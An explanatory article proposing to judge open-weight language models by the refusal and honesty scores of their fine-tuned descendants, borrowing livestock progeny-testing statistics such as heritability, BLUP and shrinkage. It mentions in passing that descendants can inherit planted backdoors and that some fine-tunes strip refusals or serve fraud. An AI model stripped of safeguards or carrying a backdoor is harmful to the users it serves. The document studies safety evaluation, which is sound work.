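# Progeny testing of base models: judging an open-weight model by its fine-tuned descendants

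## What it means to judge a base model by its descendants

Progeny testing is a method from animal breeding that estimates an animal's worth as a parent from the measured performance of its offspring. Dairy farmers have used some form of it to choose bulls for about a century. An open-weight AI model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, also has something like offspring, because other developers train it further and use or publish the results. One can therefore judge the model by how honest and capable its descendants are, and whether they refuse harmful requests, when many people make them for many purposes, including harmful ones.

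### Progeny testing in animals

The simplest way to improve a herd is to measure every animal and breed from the best. Dairy breeders can measure milk yield only in cows, but bulls also pass on genes for it to their daughters. Rendel and Robertson, writing about selection within a single closed herd, described judging a bull by its progeny as a way to make up for its lack of a milk record. The breeder mates the bull with many cows, waits until the daughters give milk, and compares their yields with those of other cows.

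The breeder wants to know the bull's breeding value, which is twice the expected deviation of its offspring from the population average. The deviation is doubled because each calf gets only half its genes from the bull. If a bull mates with average cows and its daughters, averaged over a large enough number, give 200 kg more milk a year than the population average, its breeding value is +400 kg.

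Breeders also judge by offspring when measuring a trait means killing the animal, as it does for beef traits. *Characteristics of meat production traits in the Hungarian Simmental herd* rates 111 sires by the carcasses of 1,162 slaughtered sons, 5 to 31 per sire, born to cows that the researchers selected at random.

Progeny testing is also useful for weakly inherited traits. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between animals. An animal's own record is a good guide to a highly heritable trait, and it is available years before any offspring's record could be. When heritability is low, the animal's own record mostly reflects feed, weather and luck, but most of the luck cancels out in an average over fifty offspring. *Progeny Testing in the Breeding of Farm Animals* (1952) lists four sources of evidence about an animal (its own merit, its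 ancestors, its collateral relatives and its progeny) and states that their relative importance depends on heritability.

American bull associations were comparing daughters with their dams by about 1915. The comparison was crude because mother and daughter had given milk in different years, and because nobody adjusted small samples toward the average, so a bull with a few lucky daughters could rank near the top. Jay Lush, who moved to Iowa State College in 1930, did more than anyone to give the practice a statistical basis. Chapman (1987), in *Jay Laurence Lush*, traces the work through the textbook *Animal Breeding Plans* (1937) to a 1947 paper, in which Lush argued that selection "consists only of predicting the breeding value" of each candidate and then keeping or culling it. The same paper showed that family averages have the greatest advantage over individual records when family members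 resemble each other least.

Artificial insemination spread in the 1940s and gave a single bull hundreds or thousands of daughters across many herds, which let breeders begin to separate the bull's contribution from the farmer's. From the early 1950s Charles Henderson developed statistical models that estimate both together, but Cornell University lacked the computing power to run them routinely until 1972. Testing bulls through their daughters was also slow and expensive. Japan began its program in 1969 with 180 young bulls, whose daughters were milked at government test stations, and *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan* notes that the expense of the stations limited how many bulls they could handle. Breeders now combine daughters' records with DNA tests, as Whitt, Tauer and Huson (2019) describe in *Bull efficiency using dairy genetic traits*.

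### Base models and their descendants

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. A model that has had only this training continues text: given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses. It makes the model follow requests and, if the developer includes suitable examples, decline some of them. Many developers publish both versions. A base model is whichever open-weight version someone starts from, pretrained-only or instruction-tuned. (Many papers reserve the phrase for the pretrained-only version, so it pays to check.)

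Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from existing weights, and it takes little compute. The image models in *Match & Choose* (2025) took 2 to 8 hours of processor time to fine-tune, orders of magnitude less than their original training. Much of the saving comes from low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix *W*, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters 16 columns wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Because the base model's weights don't change, the adapter can be shared as a small separate file.

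A descendant is any model made from a base model by further training, directly or through intermediate models. A recipe is everything that turns the base model into the descendant: the data, training method, settings and the random seed that determines the random choices made during training. People also make new models by merging, which combines the weights of two or more existing models, sometimes by simple averaging, so a merged model has several parents.

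A base model's parental value is the expected deviation of its descendants' scores from the average over all base models under the same recipes. Cattle breeders double the corresponding deviation because a calf gets only half its genes from the bull. A fine-tuned model starts from all of its parent's weights, so no doubling is needed. The analogy is also loose because the recipe corresponds to both the cow and the farm.

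*Inherited Weights* (2026) gives a reason to expect descendants to resemble their base model: fine-tuning usually changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights. A descendant inherits most of the base model's factual knowledge, its tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into pieces), and the associations and opinions it absorbed in pretraining. It also inherits some things that a user cannot see, such as memorized data or a planted backdoor, and is bound by the base model's license. This does not settle whether refusal or honesty is inherited as reliably as vocabulary.

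The pretrained-only model most resembles the bull, though it does sometimes refuse. In one set of trials, three small pretrained-only models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat-tuned counterparts. But the figure depends heavily on how the tester presents the request. One of the three, Gemma 2 9B, mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in the format its chat version expects, so the testers had to alter the format before they could score it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opening words of a reply matter too. When the researchers supplied those words and let the model continue, different openings produced different patterns of refusal and compliance, which they matched to different types of training text. On mathematics, supplying two opening tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's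 score on a standard problem set from 42% to 78% without changing its weights.

A bull gives no milk, so it has no milk record of its own. Similarly, a pretrained-only model can refuse requests, but it has no settled refusal rate that could serve as its record. An instruction-tuned base model does have a usable score of its own, meaning its result on a test before any further training, so anyone who wants to judge it by its descendants has to explain why that score is not enough.

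### The argument for the test

The case for judging base models this way rests on four premises:

1. An open-weight model affects the world largely through its descendants.
2. Its own score predicts their behavior poorly.
3. Descendants made for a test resemble those that others will make.
4. Base models differ by more than the noise among descendants.

Progeny testing rests on several assumptions, and each can fail separately. If people mostly run open-weight models as released, the descendants matter little. If base models rank in the same order by their own scores as by their descendants' average scores, progeny testing adds nothing to a test that takes much less work. If the descendants made in the laboratory are unlike the ones people actually make, the result may be precise but not apply to the latter. And if two descendants of one base model differ as much as descendants of two different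 base models, someone choosing between those base models has little reason to prefer either.

Any estimate of how much influence base models have through their descendants has to start with records of parentage, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face keeps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these records to draw family trees among 1.86 million models. Raw counts of descendants are misleading, however, because many involve no new training. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) examined roughly 151,000 parent–child pairs and found that a large portion of the reuse only converts the parent to a more compact number format. Data on how much each descendant is used would be better, but it is harder to get because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff need not upload it anywhere. Even good usage data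 would not measure the stakes, since one descendant trained to assist with crime could matter more than a thousand that sort customer emails.

To find out whether models' own scores predict their descendants' behavior, a researcher would score many base models, fine-tune each with the same recipes, score the results, and compare the two rankings. Only the order matters here. Suppose three instruction-tuned models refuse 95%, 90% and 85% of harmful requests, and their descendants average 75%, 70% and 65%. Every family has lost 20 points, but the model with the highest score of its own is still the best parent. If the descendants instead averaged 60%, 80% and 70%, that model would be the worst parent.

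Work of this kind exists for capability, but refusal and honesty need their own measurements. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tests whether measurements taken before fine-tuning predict which of two models will do better afterwards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics benchmarks rank the same models differently when applied directly, but agree much better once every model has had the same kind of brief training on the task. If so, a model's own score partly measures its familiarity with the test. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,934 public models and found that knowing a model's relatives raised the correlation between its predicted and actual benchmark results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Relatives include both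 parents and siblings, so the finding gives some support to own scores and some to progeny.

A panel is a fixed set of recipes applied to every base model under comparison. Like Japan's test stations for dairy cattle, it makes the comparison fair by keeping conditions uniform, but the descendants it produces may not resemble those made in practice. Dairy breeders face the same problem because conditions on farms differ from those at stations. Bulls' genetic merit for milk correlates at about 0.85 to 0.95 between North America and Europe, but at 0.75 or lower between those regions and countries such as New Zealand, where cows graze. For models, good evidence would come from comparing a panel's ranking of base models with a ranking of the same models based on descendants made by outside developers.

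It is hard to get a representative sample of models fine-tuned by strangers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models, cut them to about 1,300 by keyword, and chose a few per base model from those with the best documentation. The sample included models trained on harmful data and models with refusal removed, but the paper describes it as biased toward publicly documented models. People who fine-tune a model for fraud presumably write less documentation. Fine-tuning recipes also change from year to year, so a panel that was representative when designed may not stay representative.

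The last premise concerns noise, which can be measured only by repeating training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed even between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. With only one descendant per base model, researchers cannot tell such differences from differences between the base models. Estimating the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in descendants' scores that lies between base models, requires several base models, several recipes and several seeds for each combination. Two base models are too few, even with many checkpoints from each.

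If the share were low, the test would still work, just as breeders can still use progeny tests for traits with low heritability, but it would be expensive because it would take many descendants to average out the noise. Choosing the better parent would also do little to determine how any one descendant behaves.

### What already exists

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply breeders' estimators to the safety of base models, so the full method is a proposal. Researchers already use parts of it under other names. Some fine-tune several models on the same data and compare what happens to their safeguards, and others rank models after equal training. *Match & Choose* comes close for image generators. It tries to predict which of 10 pretrained models will do best once fine-tuned on each of 32 datasets, but it does not consider safety.

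Other papers borrow from genetics for different purposes. The closest to progeny testing may be *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), which uses the breeder's equation to explain why image models degrade when developers repeatedly fine-tune them on their own output. The equation predicts the next generation's average from the selected parents' average and the heritability. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees and uses the results to predict benchmark scores. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation, which describes how selection shifts the average of a trait, for reinforcement learning. Their population consists of one model's possible outputs, so it has no parents or offspring in the breeder's sense.

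Saad Saoud (2026), in *Machine Zygote*, went furthest in copying a breeding experiment. He crossed four simulated founders in every combination of sire and dam and measured 640 offspring before any learning. These were small simulated controllers, not language models. Parentage, including interactions between sire and dam, accounted for 36% to 53% of the modeled variation in five traits. Saad Saoud declines to call that figure heritability, partly because the four founders were fixed choices and not a sample from a breeding population. The same objection applies to any comparison of four or five hand-picked base models.

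## Estimating a base model's value as a parent

### Records and breeding values

Heritability, the word Saad Saoud avoided, describes a population. An individual animal has a phenotype, which is any measured trait, such as the weight of its fleece. It also has a breeding value, which is the part of its deviation from the average that comes from the sum of its genes' separate effects. Nobody can measure this directly. The rest of the deviation is the residual, which includes the effects of feed, weather and illness, and any effects of particular gene combinations. An offspring gets a random half of each parent's genes, which breaks up those combinations, so only the summed effects pass predictably to the next generation.

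A parent's transmitting ability is the advantage its average offspring gets from it, which is half the parent's breeding value. The bull described earlier, with a breeding value of +400 kg, has a transmitting ability of +200 kg. ICBF, the Irish cattle-breeding federation, gives the example of two bulls with predicted transmitting abilities of 200 kg and 150 kg of milk. If their mates are equally good, the first bull's daughters should average 50 kg more per lactation than the second's.

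In *Principles of Estimation of Breeding Values*, Van der Werf uses five hypothetical rams from a flock that averages 4.0 kg of wool to show how these quantities are related. A breeder could not know the values in the third and fourth columns for real rams.

| Fleece (kg) | Deviation from average (g) | Breeding value (g) | Residual (g) | Breeding value estimated from the fleece (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
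| 4.40 | +400 | +200 | +200 | +192 |
| 4.20 | +200 | −100 | +300 | +96 |
| 4.05 | +50 | +250 | −200 | +24 |
| 3.75 | −250 | −50 | −200 | −120 |
| 3.60 | −400 | −300 | −100 | −192 |

The best parent has only the third-heaviest fleece, and the ram with the second-heaviest fleece is a below-average parent that had good luck. Heritability, written *h*², is the variance of the breeding values divided by the variance of the fleece weights, which is 0.051 kg² / 0.106 kg², or 0.48. The breeder estimates a ram's breeding value by multiplying its deviation by 0.48, and the last column shows the results.

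Heritability is the right multiplier because it is the slope of the line that would best fit a plot of true breeding values against fleece weights for a large flock. That slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the fleece weights. Breeding values and residuals are unrelated, so the covariance equals the variance of the breeding values, and the slope is *h*². Breeders call the correlation between estimated and true breeding values the accuracy. For a single record of the animal's own, the accuracy is *h*, the square root of heritability, which is 0.69 for the fleeces and 0.50 for a trait with a heritability of 0.25.

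### Estimating from offspring

Now suppose the sire has no record, but *n* of his daughters do, each from a different dam. *Genetic Evaluations*, a set of lecture notes on livestock breeding, derives the estimate from the same regression. A daughter's breeding value is half her sire's, plus half her dam's, plus a random term for the genes she happened to inherit. All the daughters share the sire's contribution, but the other two terms and the residuals differ among them and tend to cancel out in an average.

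Let *A* be the sire's breeding value, *D* the daughters' average deviation from the population, and *V* the variance of single records. The derivation needs two quantities:

- The covariance of *A* and *D* is ½*h*²*V*, because *D* contains half of *A*.
- The variance of *D* is [¼*h*² + (1 − ¼*h*²)/*n*]*V*. Half-sisters resemble each other only through their sire, so the correlation between their records is ¼*h*². That part doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

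Dividing the first by the second and simplifying gives

estimated breeding value = 2*n*/(*n* + *k*) × *D*, where *k* = (4 − *h*²)/*h*².

The accuracy is √(*n*/(*n* + *k*)). As *n* grows, the multiplier approaches 2, the factor in the definition of breeding value. With few daughters, the multiplier is much smaller because their high average could easily be luck.

When heritability is 0.25, *k* is 3.75/0.25, or 15. The table applies the formula to a bull whose daughters average 200 kg above the population.

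| Daughters | Multiplier | Estimated breeding value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +25 kg | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +100 kg | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1.0 | +200 kg | 0.71 |
| 60 | 1.6 | +320 kg | 0.89 |
| 200 | 1.86 | +372 kg | 0.96 |

Five offspring are therefore as informative as one record of the animal's own performance, which also has an accuracy of 0.50. Setting the two accuracies equal gives a break-even number of (4 − *h*²)/(1 − *h*²) offspring, which is 4.3 at a heritability of 0.1, 7 at 0.5 and 16 at 0.8. High accuracy still takes many offspring when the trait is weakly inherited. Groen Kennisnet's *Effects of number of offspring on the accuracy* reports that an accuracy of 0.85 takes 10 offspring at a heritability of 0.8 and 48 at 0.2.

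Records from siblings can't replace records from offspring. In van der Werf's figures, a thousand half-siblings give an accuracy of at most 0.50, while a thousand offspring give at least 0.98. Half-siblings show what the shared parent passes on to an average offspring, but not which half of that parent's genes the animal being evaluated received.

### The calculation for models

Models have no halving of genes, so the factors of one half disappear. The nearest case in livestock would be a set of clones raised on different farms. Dekkers's *Deterministic Models for EBV* gives a general formula in which the relationship between the candidate and the measured animals is ½ for offspring and 1 for clones. At a heritability of 0.25, five clones give an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for five half-sib offspring.

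For models, the score of each descendant can be written as

score = average + base-model effect + residual.

The average covers all base models under the same recipes. The base-model effect is the parental value defined earlier, and every descendant of that base model shares it. The residual holds whatever differs between descendants of the same parent: the recipe, the random seed and the error in the test itself. (A panel that gives every base model the same recipes lets researchers take the recipes' average effects out of the residual.)

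Two variances then determine how much to trust an average. One is the variance of the base-model effects and the other is the variance of the residuals. The intraclass correlation is the first divided by their sum. The ratio λ is the second divided by the first. If a base model has *n* descendants and their average is *D* above the overall average, then

estimated parental value = *n*/(*n* + λ) × *D*.

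Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the overall average, most strongly where there is least data. The breeders' *k* is the same ratio. The variance in what sires transmit is only a quarter of the variance in breeding values, so at a heritability of 0.25 the intraclass correlation among half-sisters is 1/16, and *k* is 15/16 divided by 1/16, or 15.

In an invented example, researchers fine-tune many base models and score the descendants from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests. The variance between base models is 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and the variance among descendants of the same base model is 225 (15 points). The intraclass correlation is 100/325, or 0.31, and λ is 2.25. One base model's descendants average 10 points above the rest.

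| Descendants tested | Weight | Estimated parental value | 95% range for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | +3.1 | −13.2 to +19.4 |
| 5 | 0.69 | +6.9 | −4.0 to +17.8 |
| 20 | 0.90 | +9.0 | +2.8 to +15.2 |
| 100 | 0.98 | +9.8 | +6.9 to +12.7 |

The ranges assume normally distributed effects and known values for the two variances. With five descendants, the researchers could not rule out that this base model is a below-average parent. Cattle breeders face similar uncertainty. A cattle version of *Principles of Estimation of Breeding Values* considers a bull with an estimated breeding value of +4.5 kg for yearling weight. Even with records from his parents, himself and 20 offspring, the 95% range is −1.4 to +10.3 kg. Narrowing it to +2.9 to +6.0 kg takes about 600 offspring.

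A new descendant's score is hard to predict even when the parent's value is well estimated. After twenty tests, the best prediction for a new descendant of the invented model is still 9 points above average, but the 95% range around it is about 30 points either way, because the new descendant has its own residual. Testing more descendants hardly narrows that range, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests has to test that model.

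If every base model has the same number of descendants, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. If the numbers differ, the order can change too. Among public models they differ widely, since a popular base model may have thousands of descendants and an obscure one a handful. Suppose model A's three descendants average 12 points above the rest, and model B's twenty descendants average 10 points above. With λ at 2.25, the estimates are +6.9 for A and +9.0 for B, so B looks like the better parent despite its lower average.

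The clone comparison fails in one respect. If a parent and its clones live under similar conditions, the parent's own record is as useful as one more clone's. But a base model's own score comes from before fine-tuning, which can shift all of its descendants' scores in the same direction. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) includes ten variants of a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made with different data, settings and seeds. The base model solved 63% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the variants solved between 14% and 41%, so even the best variant was 22 points below its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a similar pattern in model labels such as license and language, where two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

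A drop in scores is misleading only if it is larger for some base models than for others, and a single family of ten variants cannot show whether it is.

### Estimating the variances

In practice, the researchers have to estimate both variances from the same descendants. They can estimate the residual variance by computing the variance within each family (the descendants of one base model) and averaging the results. The family averages are expected to vary more than the base models' true values do, because each average still includes some luck. In the invented example, with five descendants per family, the averages would have an expected variance of 100 + 225/5, or 145, so the researchers would subtract 45 to recover the variance of 100 between base models.

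The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of base models, and few comparisons include many of them. Suppose the family averages turn out to have a variance of 145. With four base models, the 95% range for the intraclass correlation is roughly 0.01 to 0.90, even if the residual variance is known to be 225. With thirty base models, it is 0.17 to 0.49. Adding descendants to the four families would make each parent's average more precise, but the sample would still include only four parents.

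The weights are less sensitive to λ when a model has many descendants. With twenty descendants, λ = 1 gives a weight of 0.95 and λ = 5 gives 0.80, so the invented model's estimate would stay between 8.0 and 9.5 points. With five descendants, the estimate would be 8.3 points at λ = 1 and 5.0 at λ = 5.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to use the same statistics. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model with shrinkage to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 language models. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A similar scale would suit refusal rates, because a base model whose descendants refuse 97% of harmful requests cannot score 10 percentage points higher.

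Published intraclass correlations depend on what the researchers group together. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark for repeated runs of one model on the same tasks. A high value there means that running a task again adds little information. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) groups results by model, which is closer to what a progeny test needs. Differences between its six models accounted for 0.044 of the variation in ratings of how related items were, 0.361 in hallucinations while reading and 0.491 in accuracy in recognizing earlier material. So one set of models can be nearly interchangeable on one trait and very different on another. The paper treats its findings as specific to those six models, and none of the figures from either paper describes descendants.

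The largest set of relevant scores comes from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of public models on six benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in scores across more than 4,000 of these models. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43.1% of the variation, differences between contributors for 8.6%, and differences between model architectures for 4.2%. The architecture figure doesn't measure the share due to base models, because one architecture can cover many base models of different sizes. The study links about 40% of the variation to size, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are variants of a few base models, so analyses that treat them as independent will look more precise than they are.

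### Many parents at once

The formulas so far assume that every family faced the same conditions and that the parents are unrelated. Neither is true on real farms. In another of van der Werf's examples, a ram named Bert grows 4.8 kg of wool in a flock averaging 4.2 kg, and John grows 4.5 kg in a flock averaging 3.8 kg. John is better relative to his flock. But if Bert's flock averages more because its owner bought better rams, that correction is unfair to Bert. The estimates of the rams and of the flocks therefore depend on each other.

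Henderson's method, best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), estimates both together. It chooses the herd effects and sire effects that minimize

(sum of squared residuals) + λ × (sum of squared sire effects).

The first term favors estimates that fit the records. The second penalizes large sire effects, so a sire gets a large estimate only if enough records support it. With a single sire and a known average, the solution is *n*/(*n* + λ) times the daughters' average deviation, the same shrinkage as above.

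Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP Is a Good Thing*, works through a case with nine cows in three herds. Sires A and B have one daughter each, C has two and D has five. D has daughters in every herd, which makes it possible to compare the others. All of D's daughters yield 100 and all the rest yield 110. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty on sire effects, puts A, B and C each 10 units above D. With Robinson's λ of 10, BLUP gives +0.40 for A, +0.52 for B, +0.76 for C and −1.67 for D. C ranks above A and B because he has two daughters. The gap between C and D falls from 10 units to about 2.4, which is reasonable because nine cows provide little evidence about sires when most variation lies within families.

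When the sires are related, the penalty changes to discourage very different estimates for close relatives. A bull's record then also shifts the estimates for his sons and half-brothers. Van der Werf (2017), in *Best Linear Unbiased Prediction*, describes the result as the best set of weights for all available sources of information. Bennet Cassell, in a 2004 column on how the USDA evaluates dairy cattle, measured those sources in "daughter equivalents". For judging a cow, her own complete lactation record was worth 4.7 daughters, close to the five calculated above. A very well-tested sire and a moderately well-tested dam were together worth 8.3. The USDA's method also included a term for daughters of one sire in one herd, so that forty daughters on a single well-run farm would not count as forty independent tests. Likewise, a base model's public descendants are not fully independent tests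 when a single developer makes most of them.

Anyone applying BLUP to base models would have to decide how related they are. For cattle, the numbers come from genetics. Half-siblings, for example, share on average a quarter of their genes by descent. No such rule exists for two models from the same company that share most of their training data but differ in size. The analyst could estimate the resemblance from scores or add a term for each developer. Either way, the data have to be connected. Stalder, Stewart and Kemp explain in *Performance Records on Relatives* that breeders cannot compare sires A and B, used only in herds 1 and 2, with sires C and D, used only in herd 3. Similarly, if one laboratory fine-tunes two base models on its own data and a second laboratory fine-tunes two others on different data, no statistical method can separate the effects of the base models from those of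 the laboratories.

BLUP can also correct for some kinds of selection. In another of Robinson's examples, fifty cows average 100 kg of butterfat in their first lactation. The farmer keeps forty of them, which averaged 110 kg, and they average 140 kg in their second. Comparing 140 with 100 gives an increase of 40 kg, which is too high because the forty were better cows than the original fifty. Comparing 140 with the forty cows' own earlier average gives 30 kg, which is too low because part of that average was luck. If the correlation between lactations is ½, about half of their 10 kg advantage was lasting, so the fair baseline is 105 kg and the estimated increase is 35 kg. The correction works because the analysis includes the first records of the ten cows that left. Developers who publish only their best fine-tuned model usually leave no public record of the others, which a similar correction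 would need.

BLUP estimates are "unbiased" in the sense that they are right on average across all parents, but Robinson notes that this doesn't hold for a parent with a given true effect. In the invented example, a base model whose true parental value is −10 would get an average estimate of −6.9 from five descendants. Shrinkage is best for keeping errors small overall, but someone trying to avoid a dangerously bad parent has reason to look at the lower end of the range as well, or to test more descendants before deciding.

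### Heritability in evolved robots

Breeders can also estimate heritability by plotting each offspring's trait against the average of its two parents' traits. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates *h*². De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) applied this method to simulated robots built from blocks and joints in *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*. They evolved populations of 100 robots for 50 generations, selecting for speed over a flat surface.

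One study compared two ways of storing a robot's design. The first was a tree that listed each part and where it attached. The second, an L-system, was a set of rewriting rules that the computer expanded into building instructions, so a small change in the rules could alter the whole body. In the first generation, the heritability of speed was 0.74 with the tree and 0.35 with the L-system. For the number of limbs, it was 0.83 with the tree and 0.67 with the L-system. Heritability was also higher with the tree for the other three traits measured.

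Heritability should predict how fast a population responds to selection, and it did in this case. The L-system populations started with more varied speeds and some faster robots, but the tree populations improved more quickly over the first ten generations. This compares only two designs, but it shows that the breeders' ratio can be useful for things without biological genes.

The low L-system values must come from mutation and from instructions whose effects depend on one another, because the environment, a flat surface, was the same for every robot. In later generations the L-system robots became nearly identical, and the heritability estimates began to fluctuate. De Carlo and colleagues explain that they were by then fitting a line through a tight cluster of points.

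A researcher could plot descendants' average scores against their base models' own scores in the same way, but the slope would not be a heritability. The earlier hypothetical models that refused 95%, 90% and 85% of requests, with descendants averaging 60%, 80% and 70%, give a slope of −1, and a heritability can't be negative. The slope shows how well a base model's own score predicts its descendants' scores, whereas the intraclass correlation shows how strongly descendants of the same base model resemble each other. Here, each base model's descendants could be very similar even though base models with higher scores tended to have descendants with lower averages.

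### What the ratios depend on

A heritability estimate applies to one trait in one population under one range of conditions. Genes give cattle four legs, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero because nearly all cattle have four and the exceptions are mostly due to accidents. An intraclass correlation for base models has the same limitation. If all the base models in a comparison refused equally often, the correlation would be zero even if each passed on its refusal behavior perfectly.

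The ratio also doesn't show how large the differences are. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point between base models and 4.9 points within families. The intraclass correlation is 0.04, and it hardly matters which base model a developer picks, because all the descendants behave much alike. If the standard deviations are 5 and 24.5 points, the correlation is still 0.04, but the descendants vary widely, and the choice between two base models could change the average by 5 or 10 points. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports both variances.

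Changing the recipes changes the ratio too. Adding harmful datasets to a panel would probably increase the variation within families, which would lower the intraclass correlation if the differences between base models stayed the same. But it might also expose differences between base models that ordinary fine-tuning leaves hidden, which would raise the correlation. A λ estimated from customer-service fine-tunes is therefore little help in deciding how many descendants to test when the recipes are meant to remove refusals.

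Shrinkage also assumes that the base models belong to one population, so that their average is a sensible starting guess for each. *Genetic Evaluations* explains that livestock breeders, similarly, can compare breeding values only within a population, because each value is a deviation from that population's average. If a developer released a base model designed to keep its safeguards through further training, and the design worked, shrinking the model's estimate toward the average of ordinary models would understate its value. The error could be large if only a few descendants had been tested. An analyst could shrink such models toward their own average instead, but would need several of them to estimate that average.

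## Why the spread among descendants matters as well as the average

The formulas above use one residual variance for every family, as if the descendants of each base model were equally varied. If some base models have more varied descendants than others, the one whose descendants have the best average isn't always the best choice.

Suppose a company will use a fine-tuned model only if it refuses at least 60% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Descendants of base model A refuse 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and descendants of base model B refuse 78%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. B has the higher parental value, but the 60% minimum is only 1.8 standard deviations below its average, compared with 3 for A. If both families' scores follow a normal distribution, about 3.6% of B's descendants fall below the minimum, compared with about 0.1% of A's.

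B still has an advantage for other purposes. A randomly chosen descendant of B outscores a randomly chosen descendant of A about 61% of the time. B also has fewer failures at any limit above 72. At 72, the two families are equal, with 27% of their descendants below the limit.

### Inherited variance in livestock

Animal breeders have studied whether some parents have more variable offspring than others, partly because buyers often pay more for groups of similar animals. Two bulls could have the same breeding value for weight, but one's calves might respond more strongly to small, unrecorded differences in feed, temperature or illness. His calves would then vary more in weight, even on the same farm.

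*Genetic analysis of environmental variation* (Hill and Mulder, 2010) reviewed estimates for species including pigs, sheep, chickens, rabbits and snails. The median heritability of the residual variance was 3%, yet a change of one genetic standard deviation would alter the variance by a median of 30%. Both figures can be true because the heritability refers to single records, and one record is very weak evidence of how variable an animal's relatives are.

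To estimate these effects, breeders need a method that handles averages and variances together. Rönnegård, Felleki and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic heterogeneity of residual variance*, proposed using a double hierarchical generalized linear model, which works in a loop:

1. Fit the usual BLUP model to the records and calculate each record's residual.
2. Square the residuals, and scale each one up to correct for the fact that fitting the model to a record makes its residual too small.
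3. Fit a second model to the squared residuals, in which each animal has an effect on the logarithm of the variance. This model shrinks its estimates too.
4. Use the predicted variances to give noisier records less weight, then return to the first step and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The loop took ten rounds and less than three minutes on 10,060 litter sizes from 4,149 sows. Its estimates of the variance effects were close to those from an earlier Bayesian analysis of the same data.

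Mulder, Rönnegård and colleagues (2013), in *Estimation of genetic variance for macro- and micro-environmental sensitivity*, applied an extended version to the first-lactation milk yields of 142,565 Swedish Holstein cows, whose 762 sires had an average of 187 daughters each. One genetic standard deviation changed the residual variance by 21%. A bull passes on half of that effect on the log scale, so the daughters of a bull one genetic standard deviation above average would have about 11% more residual variance, or a residual standard deviation about 5% larger. Rönnegård, Felleki and colleagues (2013), in *Variance component and breeding value estimation for genetic heterogeneity of residual variance*, found a similar effect, 20%, in more than 1.6 million records from the same breed.

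Bulls with higher breeding values for milk also tended to have more variable daughters, with a genetic correlation of about 0.6. The correlation isn't positive for every trait. In American Angus cattle, Amorim, Retallick and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic heterogeneity of residual variance for growth traits in American angus Cattle*, estimated a correlation of about −0.5 for birth weight but positive correlations for weight at weaning and at one year. A high average therefore can't be used to predict spread unless someone has measured the relationship for that trait.

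All these estimates rely on complicated statistical models. Blasco, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2017) tested the idea more directly in *Selection for environmental variance of litter size in rabbits*. They measured how much each doe's litter size varied from one litter to the next, then bred one line from the most variable does and another from the least variable. After ten generations, the lines' variances differed by 45% of the original variance, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 68%. Both lines lived in the same conditions, so the difference was genetic regardless of the statistical model used. The less variable line also had larger litters, by 0.8 kits on average.

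Parents also differ in how much the random half of their genes they pass on varies from one offspring to the next. Niehoff, ten Napel and colleagues (2024, *Improving selection decisions with mating information by accounting for Mendelian sampling variances*) attribute these differences to how many genes the parent carries in two different versions and how those genes are linked. Fine-tuning involves no such halving, so if one base model's descendants vary more than another's, the difference has to come from how the base models respond to further training.

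### Two effects for each base model

The model that Hill and Mulder call exponential carries over to base models with little change:

score = average + *m* + *ε* × exp(½(*c* + *v*)).

Here *m* is the parental value, *c* is the logarithm of the typical variance within a family, *v* is the base model's effect on that logarithm, and *ε* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance among a base model's descendants is e^(*c* + *v*). If the typical variance is 50, base model A's *v* of −0.69 halves it to 25, and B's *v* of +0.69 doubles it to 100.

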